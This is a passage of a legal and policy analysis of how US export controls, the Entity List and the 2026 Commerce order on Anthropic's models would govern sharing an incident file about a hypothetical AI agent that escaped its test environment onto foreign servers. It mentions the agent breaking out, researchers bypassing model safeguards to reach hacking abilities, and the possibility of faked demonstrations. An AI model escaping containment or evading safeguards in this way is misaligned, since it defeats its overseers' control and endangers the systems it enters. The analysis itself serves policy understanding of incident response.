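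The exclusions for public information don't fully solve this problem. A model can combine information in new ways, and it writes each answer for one user rather than publishing it to everyone. The ITAR also recognize only particular channels of publication, so information that is not controlled under the EAR may still be controlled under the ITAR. *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls*, by the Canadian law firm Lavery, warns that models may repeat or combine controlled technical information from their training data.

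A Just Security article argues that when a user in China asks the question, the exporter is most defensibly the company that built and deployed the model, at least if the company keeps the weights to itself. The company decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability is strict, so a user's trick would not automatically excuse the company. This interpretation is reasonable, but the article says that neither agency had given authoritative guidance on it.

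The interpretation is harder to apply to an escaped agent than to a chatbot. Under the EAR, an exporter is someone with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. A developer that believed its test environment was sealed had not decided to send anything. Yet if the agent wrote controlled material onto a server in Shanghai, a strict reading might treat the developer as having exported it to China. An incident notice that included the transcript would then be evidence of that violation, and sending the notice might be a second one. The law is far from settled, but this risk gives the developer's lawyers a reason to object even to telling the US government.

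The same reasoning applies inside the company. Unreleased models may have fewer safeguards and greater abilities than public ones. If the Chinese engineer reruns the agent to reproduce the failure and it outputs controlled biological information, that output could be a deemed export even though no colleague shared it. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use. Under such a plan, the developer would log what employees ask internal models, restrict access and train staff in the rules. The logs would also help incident investigators, although they too might contain controlled material.

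### Item F, passage by passage

A transcript in item F will rarely have a single classification. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to the response team in San Francisco, assuming no member has a green card or works for a listed organization.

| Passage in the transcript | British or Canadian colleague | Chinese colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Published science, or general laboratory technique | Usually no license | Usually no license |
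| Unpublished method for producing most listed pathogens and toxins | Usually no license | BIS license |
| The same for two specially restricted toxins | BIS license | BIS license |
| Technical data on an agent modified for military use | State Department authorization | State Department authorization, normally refused |
| Unpublished method for breaking encryption | Probably free or covered by an exception | Depends on an encryption exception |

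The biological rows use the control list as of August 2026. eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* has an entry for technology to develop or produce listed pathogens and toxins, and some of their genetic elements. The entry covers only technology "required" for that purpose, so advice that applies equally to growing a harmless organism should fall outside it. Something the agent worked out about one listed virus in particular might be covered.

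Another entry covers technology for disposing of the same materials. In a biological emergency where someone had followed the agent's instructions, a foreign laboratory might need to know how to destroy the result safely. An unpublished disposal method could require a license for China, just as a production method does. Standard decontamination advice is public and would not need a license.

Incident details with military content must be analyzed under the ITAR. The control list refers readers to the ITAR for technical data directly related to military biological agents or to some detection equipment. The detection data includes alarm settings and algorithms developed with Defense Department funding. A transcript from an agent that helped improve a military sensor could therefore fall under the ITAR even if the work was wholly defensive. Nuclear content may fall under separate Energy Department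 rules or the stricter regime for Restricted Data.

Oddly, the rules for cryptographic content may restrict an explanation more than the code it explains. The EAR have entries for "cryptanalytic items", roughly tools for defeating encryption, and for related software. An explanation of a newly found weakness could be technology for developing such a tool, and showing it to a foreign colleague would then be a deemed export. For encryption source code, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses a narrower definition of export. It covers sending the code out of the country, including by making it available online without precautions, and transferring it within the United States to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate, but not showing it to an individual colleague in California. It is uncertain whether a program that breaks encryption qualifies as encryption source code. If it does,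 the Chinese engineer could read the program but perhaps not a page explaining how it works. A license exception for encryption items may remove this difference for a company's own employees.

Someone must read the transcript before anyone can sort it this way. A biologist has to judge whether a passage is dangerous, new or merely wrong, and the biologist on this team is Canadian. She can probably read most of the pathogen material without a license, but she needs State Department authorization for anything military, and she can't tell which passages are military until she has read them. The American lead, who knows less about what to look for, would have to read the transcript first.

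## Controls on model weights and model access

A transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion, but a foreign expert needs the model itself (item G of the incident file) to find out whether the agent would do the same again or whether a fix works. The developer can hand over the weights or give the expert remote access. The developer can end remote access at any time, but can't take back a copy of the weights, which can also be run without the developer's safeguards. US export law has traditionally made a similar distinction, treating software sent abroad as an export but not software that a foreigner uses on an American server.

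Recent events have made that line less clear. BIS added model weights to its control list in January 2025, never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026, before the removal, the Commerce Department ordered one developer to get a license before giving foreigners even remote access to two of its models.

### ECCN 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also created export control entry ECCN 4E091. This entry required a license to export the weights of closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. According to the law firm King & Spalding, open-weight models and closed models below that threshold were exempt. Because the threshold measured only the computation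 used in training, a smaller model trained specifically for hacking would not have needed a license.

The rule also covered weights that a company produced abroad using advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. Another provision made it a warning sign for American cloud companies if a US subsidiary of a foreign firm paid to train an advanced model and then took delivery of the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

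BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie concluded that ECCN 4E091 had "effectively been removed", but the announcement did not amend the EAR, and the entry stayed there for another 18 months.

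In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a "rule". Agencies must submit rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. The Senate printed GAO's decision in its record on May 18, 2026 (congress.wiki, 2026). Senators usually have such decisions printed when GAO has found a rule, because printing starts the period for a vote, so GAO probably found that the press release was one. In practice little changed. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance".

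The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already tried to clean up the regulatory text. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19 in the new chip rule, where it wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

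### What still applies to weights

No control written specifically for model weights appears to remain. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, reports that BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 along with the rule on foreign-produced weights, the warning for cloud companies, the license requirement and the definition of "model weights". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the parts it names concern chips. The new controls that BIS describes in the November rule also concern chips and data centers.

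Model weights have no entry of their own on the control list, so the general rules still apply. The weights of an American closed model are probably EAR99, so a developer could usually send them to an ordinary Chinese company without a license. The weights of an agent specially trained for hacking might instead fall under the entries for intrusion tools. The EAR does not cover open weights that anyone may download and pass on, because they are published.

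Deleting the definition also reopened the question of whether weights are technology or software. BIS had listed them as technology, but without that entry they could also count as compiled software. Emailing weights to Shanghai is an export either way, but sharing them with the Chinese engineer in San Francisco would not be one if they are compiled software, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs.

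Because of this gap, the published rules are a poor guide to what the government would tolerate, as Anthropic discovered in June. The gap may seem harmless because nobody expects developers to share their model weights, their most valuable asset, with strangers.

### The order of June 12, 2026

An entry on the control list is public and applies to every exporter. BIS can also send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for exports that may not require one under the published rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader restriction.

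On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It covered Mythos 5, which was strong at hacking, and Fable 5, a version of it that Anthropic had released widely after blocking it from cybersecurity tasks. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

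Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check each user's nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, even though Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex to his second letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) reported that the permission included foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but a list of vetted organizations is easier to supervise than a product with hundreds of millions of users.

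On June 30, Lutnick told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The models had been under the order for 18 days. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick had noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he gave no details.

### The legal basis and the security case

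Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

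The security case began when a US company, according to Mayer Brown, told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach capabilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working attack code. If that was true, a foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary account could perhaps have done the same. Mayer Brown accepts that public information gave the government a factual basis for seeing a risk.

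Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the government's response disproportionate. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In his letter, Lutnick named the danger but did not explain how serious the flaw was, and outsiders could not tell which account was right.

The government's case is weaker on the breadth of the order. Section 744.22 concerns specific countries, yet the license requirement covered every foreign person everywhere. The risk of diversion is a partial defense, because a control limited to China would not stop a reseller in a third country from passing an item to a forbidden customer. That reasoning could justify restrictions on anonymous foreign accounts, but it is much less persuasive for a British engineer whom Anthropic had hired and could supervise. Mayer Brown called the use of these grounds for a worldwide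 requirement "without precedent".

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, what would have to happen for Commerce to lift the order, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817.

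At a House hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), Kessler said there had been no interagency review and the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models.

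This explains the usual procedure for is-informed letters, but it doesn't obviously answer the members' question about section 4817, because Lutnick had also invoked that section. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected more generally that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

### Is access an export?

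Before June 2026, the treatment of remote access seemed fairly settled. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS had not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export, as long as the foreign user could not download the program and received no source code, license key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarizes this position. Industry relied on that position to sell cloud services abroad.

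Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI models. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release of its technology.

Mayer Brown also notes that technology has to be information needed for some item, and Lutnick did not say which item the models were needed for. He could have argued instead that a model is software, but if it counts as compiled software, showing it to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. Neither classification easily supports the whole order.

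The government's best reply is probably that enough access to a model can transfer some of what its weights contain through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the EAR don't treat showing someone a compiled program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The legal analogy is good, but distillation may be far more practical than reconstructing source code.

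The essay also goes too far in suggesting that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exclusion for published software because Fable 5 was so widely available. The exclusion is for software that the public can copy and pass on, and Anthropic had made only the model's answers available.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The order was withdrawn a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that authority.

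The November chip rule did not resolve the matter, because it does not define the remote use of software as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position without entirely reversing it. Anyone who gives a foreign expert access to a model today can still cite the old opinions, but in June the Commerce Department acted as though they did not apply.

Licensing of weights could also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

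### How an unlisted model can become controlled overnight

The EAR still apply to an EAR99 item, so BIS can require a license for it without changing its classification or adding an entry to the control list. BIS can impose this requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an is-informed letter, without publishing anything first.

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations on June 12, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. It would have been of little use to Lutnick because Anthropic was not sending its weights to customers, and the entry did not cover access to models.

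Even careful legal advice about an incident notice can therefore go out of date within hours. A developer may conclude on Monday that a British laboratory can rerun the agent through a remote connection, then receive a letter on Tuesday that forbids it. The laboratory may not learn why, because the letter is private. If the developer has instead sent the weights, a letter can stop it from sending more copies but cannot undo the first transfer. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer giving remote access to sending the weights, even where both are legal.

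Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable method. Once BIS has identified the capabilities that concern it, it could place models that have them in a public holding category, ECCN 0Y521. Developers would then at least know in advance which capabilities make a model subject to control.

### Did foreign safety testers lose access?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or contractual remedy. Axios reported that some allies' cyber capabilities had suffered.

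The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, probably lost access for most or all of the 18 days, though neither it nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed this publicly. The institute counted as a foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a license to keep giving it access. The June 26 exemption probably didn't cover it, because Anthropic described the approved recipients of Mythos 5 as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

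Any interruption in the institute's wider work with American models was short. On July 23, the institute and its US counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the assessment compared Kimi K3 with leading American closed models, which were run with their safeguards disabled to measure their full ability.

An 18-day gap would matter little in routine testing, but during an incident it could cover the whole period in which a second opinion was useful. The June 26 letter also shows that the government can exempt named partners and their foreign staff. The government had no list of exempt partners ready on June 12 and took two weeks to draw one up.

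### Could the order discourage reporting?

In June, researchers found a flaw, a company told the government, and the developer lost its two best models worldwide. This may discourage reporting, because a developer that discovers a similar failure in its own agent may reasonably fear that an honest report will bring a letter from the government. It may also worry about what others will tell the government, since the warning in this case apparently came from another company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but Kessler would not confirm it.

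There is no public evidence that a developer has since withheld a report for this reason. Developers also have some incentive to report early. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order, under which a developer can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. A developer that reports a flaw early might hope to negotiate a fix, while one that stays silent risks a letter if somebody else finds it. The strength of this incentive depends on whether officials treat early reporters more gently, which can't be established from one case.

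Lutnick's license requirement covered the models but not information about them. Anthropic could presumably still describe the bypass (item D in the incident file) to a British agency, subject to the ordinary rules on technology, but it needed a license to let the agency try the bypass for itself (item G).

### Item G in three forms

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case wants a Chinese expert to confirm that its agent broke out by accident. The expert does not work for a restricted organization and has no military purpose.

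| Form | Under the published rules | Under a letter like that of June 12 | What the expert can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights handed over | An export; probably no license unless the model falls under an entry | License required | Almost anything, for as long as the expert likes |
| Supervised access | Probably no export of the model, but its answers may be controlled | License required, though the legal basis is doubtful | Whether the failure recurs with the expert's own prompts |
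| Live demonstration | Probably no export of the model, but the same caution applies to what appears on the screen | Unclear | Whether the developer can make the failure happen |

The weights are the strongest evidence a developer can give the expert, but the expert may not be able to reproduce the incident with them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies deploy and contain their models, rather than from the models' abilities alone. An agent that escaped through a badly configured test environment may do nothing unusual in a laboratory in Shanghai. The expert would also need the tools, the instructions and a copy of the faulty environment, each of which the developer would have to classify separately. It is therefore hard to justify the risk of releasing the weights for one investigation.

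Supervised access can include the original environment, because everything runs on the developer's machines. Distillation is a small risk when one person asks a few hundred questions while an engineer watches. The agent's answers are the harder problem, because the agent has to hack to reproduce the breakout and may write attack code that the developer could not lawfully email to the expert. The supervisor can hold back each answer until someone has checked it, but this makes the test slower and less independent. If the expert asks to look inside the model, such as at the weights behind a particular decision, the session begins to resemble a release of technology.

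In a live demonstration, the developer's staff run the agent while the expert watches. They can choose a harmless target in advance and hide the attack code, so the expert need not see much controlled information. Watching a program work for a few minutes seems close to the brief viewing that BIS has said is not necessarily a release. Lutnick's letter did not mention demonstrations. A lawyer could argue that showing a model's behavior does not transfer any part of the model, but after June, few lawyers would promise that the Commerce Department agreed.

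A demonstration is also the easiest form to fake. An expert could reasonably wonder whether the developer had rehearsed it with a different model. Faking it would be harder if the expert chose some of the prompts on the spot. Staff could type them in and check the answers before the expert saw them, so the expert would not use the model directly.

The problem may disappear in the reverse case. If the Chinese developer has already published its agent's weights, as several Chinese laboratories do with their models, an American expert can download them and start testing without anyone's help.

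## Restrictions that depend on who receives the information

Most of an incident file is either EAR99 or not technology, so a US developer could usually send it to an ordinary Chinese company without a license. But if the recipient were a listed laboratory in Beijing, the developer might need a license to send even two pages on repairing a server, and BIS would probably refuse it.

### What a listing does

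The Entity List is a public table of foreign companies, institutes, government bodies and individuals. For each name, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states which items need a license and how it will treat applications. The BIS *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explain that these terms vary from one entity to another. For several Chinese AI organizations, all items subject to the EAR need a license, including EAR99 technology, and BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial". License exceptions are almost never available.

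A listing doesn't forbid contact, because it restricts only exports and other transfers of items subject to the EAR. The developer can tell a listed laboratory that an agent entered its servers at 3 a.m., since that information isn't technology, and can send a link to a published analysis. But BIS treats any transaction with a listed entity as a "Red Flag" and recommends caution, so a lawyer advising during an emergency may well tell the response team to send nothing.

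The requirement applies whether the listed organization is the buyer, part of the delivery chain or the end user, so using an intermediary doesn't avoid it. It can also apply to a meeting in California, because explaining technology to a listed organization's visiting employee can count as a release to the organization.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organizations to list. It needs reasonable cause to believe that an organization is acting, or might act, against US national security or foreign policy. The organization need not have broken an export rule. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

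### Which Chinese AI organizations BIS has listed

BIS added the AI developer Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on January 16, 2025, saying that they advance China's military modernization through advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. BIS accused the academy of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support military modernization, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). Both listings cover all items subject to the EAR and carry a presumption of denial for license applications.

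The academy criticized the decision and urged BIS to reverse it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). A formal request for removal doesn't suspend a listing, which stays in force until the committee approves the request and BIS publishes the removal. BIS does not appear to have published a removal for either organization, so both are very probably still listed in December 2026. The list also includes Huawei, several units of the server maker Inspur and, since October 2019, the AI companies SenseTime, iFlytek and Megvii.

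DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese AI developer, was not on the list in June 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies the year before. The Trump administration then held back to avoid friction with Beijing. No later listing of DeepSeek seems to have been announced. An American developer can therefore send DeepSeek an EAR99 repair guide that it would need a license to send to Zhipu. The reason appears to be trade diplomacy more than any judgment that DeepSeek is safer.

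The most recent additions followed an investigation into chip smuggling. On November 24, 2026, the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, along with six companies tied to the cloud provider Megaspeed (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips. A subsidiary's listing does not normally extend to its parent company, so Alibaba's security team in Hangzhou can probably still receive technical details that its colleagues at Apex can't.

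Checking the list takes time, even with a search tool. The logs may show only a network address that belongs to a hosting company, and the hosting company may know its customer under another name. The list includes "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as an alias for Zhipu and "Zhiyuan" as one for the academy. BIS expects exporters to investigate near matches as well as exact ones, and also recipients that share an address with a listed organization. Zhipu and the academy have listed addresses in neighboring buildings of one Beijing office complex, so an exporter could easily have to investigate an unlisted start-up there.

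### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have made these checks much harder. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule extended restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties combined. A hosting firm with one listed shareholder at 30% and another at 20% would have been restricted without appearing on any list.

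The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. On the same day, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months. The Chinese ministry linked its decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that the two extensions were part of a single deal, which the governments will have to renew or abandon in January.

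For now, the older position applies. A legally separate subsidiary of a listed company doesn't need to be treated as listed, but a branch office does, because it is part of the company. BIS encourages exporters to make sure that a subsidiary is really separate and won't pass the items to its listed parent. This is difficult with an incident notice, because the parent and subsidiary may share a security team, and the subsidiary would have good reason to forward a warning.

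If the suspension lapses, a developer that wants to warn a Chinese firm within hours may first have to find out who owns it. Developers could check in advance who owns the companies they are most likely to need to warn, but an escaped agent may enter the network of a company they haven't checked.

### Military and intelligence recipients

eCFR's *Control Policy* (2026) describes two further controls that depend on the recipient's function, so they can cover an organization that is on no list. The first restricts exports to military end users and for military end uses. For China, it covers only the control-list entries named in a particular supplement to the regulations. Those entries include some ordinary encryption software but not EAR99 repair instructions, so a corrected version of an encryption program could need a license where a written explanation does not.

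Under the EAR, the term "military end user" includes national police and government intelligence organizations as well as the armed forces. A US company that reports an intrusion to China's Ministry of Public Security, the obvious place to report a computer crime, may therefore be reporting to a military end user.

The second control concerns military intelligence and applies to all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on this section for his June order against Anthropic. The control matters if the developer knows that its notice is going to an intelligence unit of the Chinese armed forces. A separate provision restricts the support US persons may give such a unit, so even help that involves no technology could be a violation.

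The developer may not know who will read the notice, because neither government has publicly named the office that will run its end of the AI incident channel. An EAR99 notice would usually raise no difficulty under these controls if Beijing chose a civilian ministry, but the same notice could need a license if it went to a military cyber unit. A ministry might also pass the notice to the military without telling anyone. A sender who had no reason to expect this would be in a much better legal position than one who had seen the military unit's name on the distribution list.

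### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

The Huawei case shows how a listing can restrict an existing exchange of security warnings. BIS listed the Chinese telecommunications company and 68 foreign affiliates on May 16, 2019, after US prosecutors had accused Huawei of crimes that included deceptive efforts to evade American law. Many American networks and customers still depended on its equipment. Within days, BIS issued a temporary general license that allowed certain dealings with Huawei without individual applications, including keeping existing networks running, supporting phones already in use and telling Huawei about security flaws.

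In August BIS extended the temporary license and listed another 46 affiliates. The following month, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended Huawei's membership on legal advice. FIRST is an international association through which companies, governments and universities share information about security threats. According to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, it had 492 teams in 92 countries at the time, and its board included representatives of Cisco and Juniper Networks.

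Huawei lost access to the special interest groups where members discuss threats in detail, and to an automated platform for sharing malware information. FIRST said it regretted the decision and had consulted extensively before concluding that the changed export rules required it. In its statement, quoted by Udemans for the news site TechNode, FIRST warned that regulation that directly affects cooperation can put "the stability and security of the internet" at risk.

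The temporary license allowed the disclosure of security flaws to Huawei, but it mostly covered flaws in Huawei's own equipment, whereas FIRST's members shared information about attacks on everyone. Malware samples are software, and Huawei could have downloaded any that an American member put on the platform. Posting a sample there did not make it "published", because only members had access. FIRST could have tried to sort each message by origin and content before Huawei saw it, but that would have defeated the purpose of an automated exchange. Its lawyers' caution was therefore reasonable, even if an arrangement narrower than suspension might have been legal.

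The press accounts describe a possible effect on Huawei's ability to repair its systems, but no specific warning that Huawei missed or flaw that went unfixed as a result. Still, this is firmer evidence than the predictions about delayed safety testing, because an organization whose purpose was to share warnings actually stopped sharing them with a member.

FIRST said it intended to work with Huawei and BIS to address any concerns about Huawei's participation. FierceTelecom called the suspension temporary, but it is not clear how long it lasted or on what terms it ended.

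### The exception BIS kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeatedly extended the temporary license, then asked the public in March 2020 whether it should continue. Of the 25 comments BIS received, 13 came from companies and trade associations, which all wanted to keep the license, and 12 came from individuals or anonymous writers, who were highly critical of Huawei, the license or the department. BIS let the license expire in August 2020, but its rule *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) moved one of the license's permissions, for cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure, into a permanent footnote to the Entity List, known as footnote 2.

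BIS found the comments on cybersecurity "particularly persuasive". One commenter wrote that phone makers, network operators and operating system developers must work together to find flaws and to write and test patches, and that Huawei took part in this work. Another warned that millions of Huawei customers in the United States and elsewhere would be left without security updates. Rural carriers were especially exposed because, according to their trade association, up to a quarter of them used Huawei equipment. BIS concluded that the footnote would serve US national security by ensuring that this security work was "not hindered by the Entity List license requirements".

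BIS refused to keep the permissions for running existing networks and supporting existing devices. Those permissions were meant to give customers time to replace Huawei's products, and BIS thought customers had had enough time. Warnings about flaws were different because they protected people who still used the equipment, regardless of what BIS thought of Huawei.

Footnote 2 has four main conditions:

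- The recipient is Huawei or one of its listed foreign affiliates.
- The information concerns security vulnerabilities in items that Huawei or an affiliate owns, possesses or controls.
- The disclosure is part of ongoing security research that is critical to keeping existing, fully operational networks and equipment sound and reliable. The networks in question are those that a third party, such as a telephone company, runs for its own customers.
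- The rest of the EAR still apply.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet. If an escaped agent used a flaw in a file-transfer program on a Huawei server, Huawei still possesses the program, even though another company made it. The third is harder to meet. A flaw in a telephone company's routers fits it well, but a flaw in a server that Huawei uses only to train its own AI models may not. The footnote also doesn't obviously cover an explanation of how the agent's safeguards failed (item D), because the safeguards belong to the American developer. Under the last condition, information with its own entry on the control list may still need a license for China.

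The footnote also does not apply to other listed companies, and the entries for Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence contain no comparable exception. Yet an American company that runs one of Zhipu's openly published models has the same reason to tell Zhipu about a flaw as a rural carrier had to tell Huawei. The academy's entry has a different footnote, which extends the license requirement to certain items made abroad.

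### Americans' personal data in the logs

A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 can pose a problem for a notice even if the EAR control nothing in it. The rule prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give China and other "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. It could matter if the agent passed through American systems before reaching Chinese ones and the developer wanted to send the complete logs.

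The rule applies when the data covers more than a set number of people over twelve months. That number, as issued, is 10,000 for health or financial data and 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as network addresses linked to device numbers or account details. Removing names or encrypting the data doesn't exempt it. Some data related to the US government is covered in any quantity.

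The rule probably doesn't prohibit sending a warning for free, because its main ban is on "data brokerage", which means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal. A developer that gives a victim the logs needed to clean its servers isn't selling anything. But if the developer hires a Chinese forensic company to examine the logs, the rule allows that vendor agreement only under government security requirements. The official business of the US government is exempt, so an agency that sends the same logs through the AI incident channel should face less risk of breaking the rule.

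The simplest precaution is to extract the agent's own traces and leave out the records of customers who were using the system at the time. A Chinese operator rarely needs those records to find an intruder. But extraction takes time and can remove context that would help the operator judge whether the developer's account is complete.

### Items B and C for three recipients

The table applies the EAR to the two items a victim most needs: the signs of intrusion with the fix (B), and details of the unpatched flaw (C). It assumes that the ministry is civilian and that no military or intelligence body is involved.

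| Information | Listed developer, such as Zhipu | Unlisted developer, such as DeepSeek | Chinese ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: network addresses and file names | No license | No license | No license |
| B: a published fix | No license | No license | No license |
| B: unpublished repair instructions, EAR99 | License required, probably refused | Usually no license | Usually no license |
| C: a warning to disconnect the program | No license | No license | No license |
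| C: a detailed account of the flaw, EAR99 | License required, probably refused | Usually no license | Usually no license |
| C: an account that could fall under the entries for intrusion software | License required, probably refused | Probably no license if the recipient is responsible for the remedy | The same, if the ministry coordinates the remedy |

The last row is the least certain. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure and incident response removes some information from a control-list entry, but that information remains subject to the EAR. It can usually be shared with DeepSeek as EAR99 technology, but sharing it with Zhipu requires a license because Zhipu is a listed recipient, and the license requirement for listed recipients covers EAR99 technology too.

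Zhipu would still receive a usable warning. It could disconnect the program, search for the agent's traces and install a patch once the program's maker published one. Until then, it would have to work out for itself how the agent got in. The developer could help indirectly by giving the full details to the maker, which has to write the patch anyway. If the maker is an American company, the export rules hardly apply.

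Asking the ministry to pass the details on is riskier. If the developer knows that its unpublished repair instructions will go to Zhipu, Zhipu is the end user, and the developer needs the same license as if it had written to Zhipu directly. If it sends the instructions for the ministry's own use, it probably doesn't need that license, but it may find that purpose hard to claim when the notice is about Zhipu's servers.

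## When incident details become classified in the United States

Most of what a developer learns about its own agent starts out unclassified. It can become classified once a US agency joins the investigation, and information the agency contributes may be classified from the start. Classification limits what officials can send through the AI incident channel, even when sharing the information doesn't require an export license.

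### The conditions for classifying information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general rules. No later order appears to have replaced it. Under the White House text, information can become classified only if it meets all of these conditions:

- An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision. The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate have this authority.
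- The US government owns, produced or controls the information, or someone else produced it for the government.
- The information falls into a listed category. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.
- The official has reason to expect that unauthorized disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

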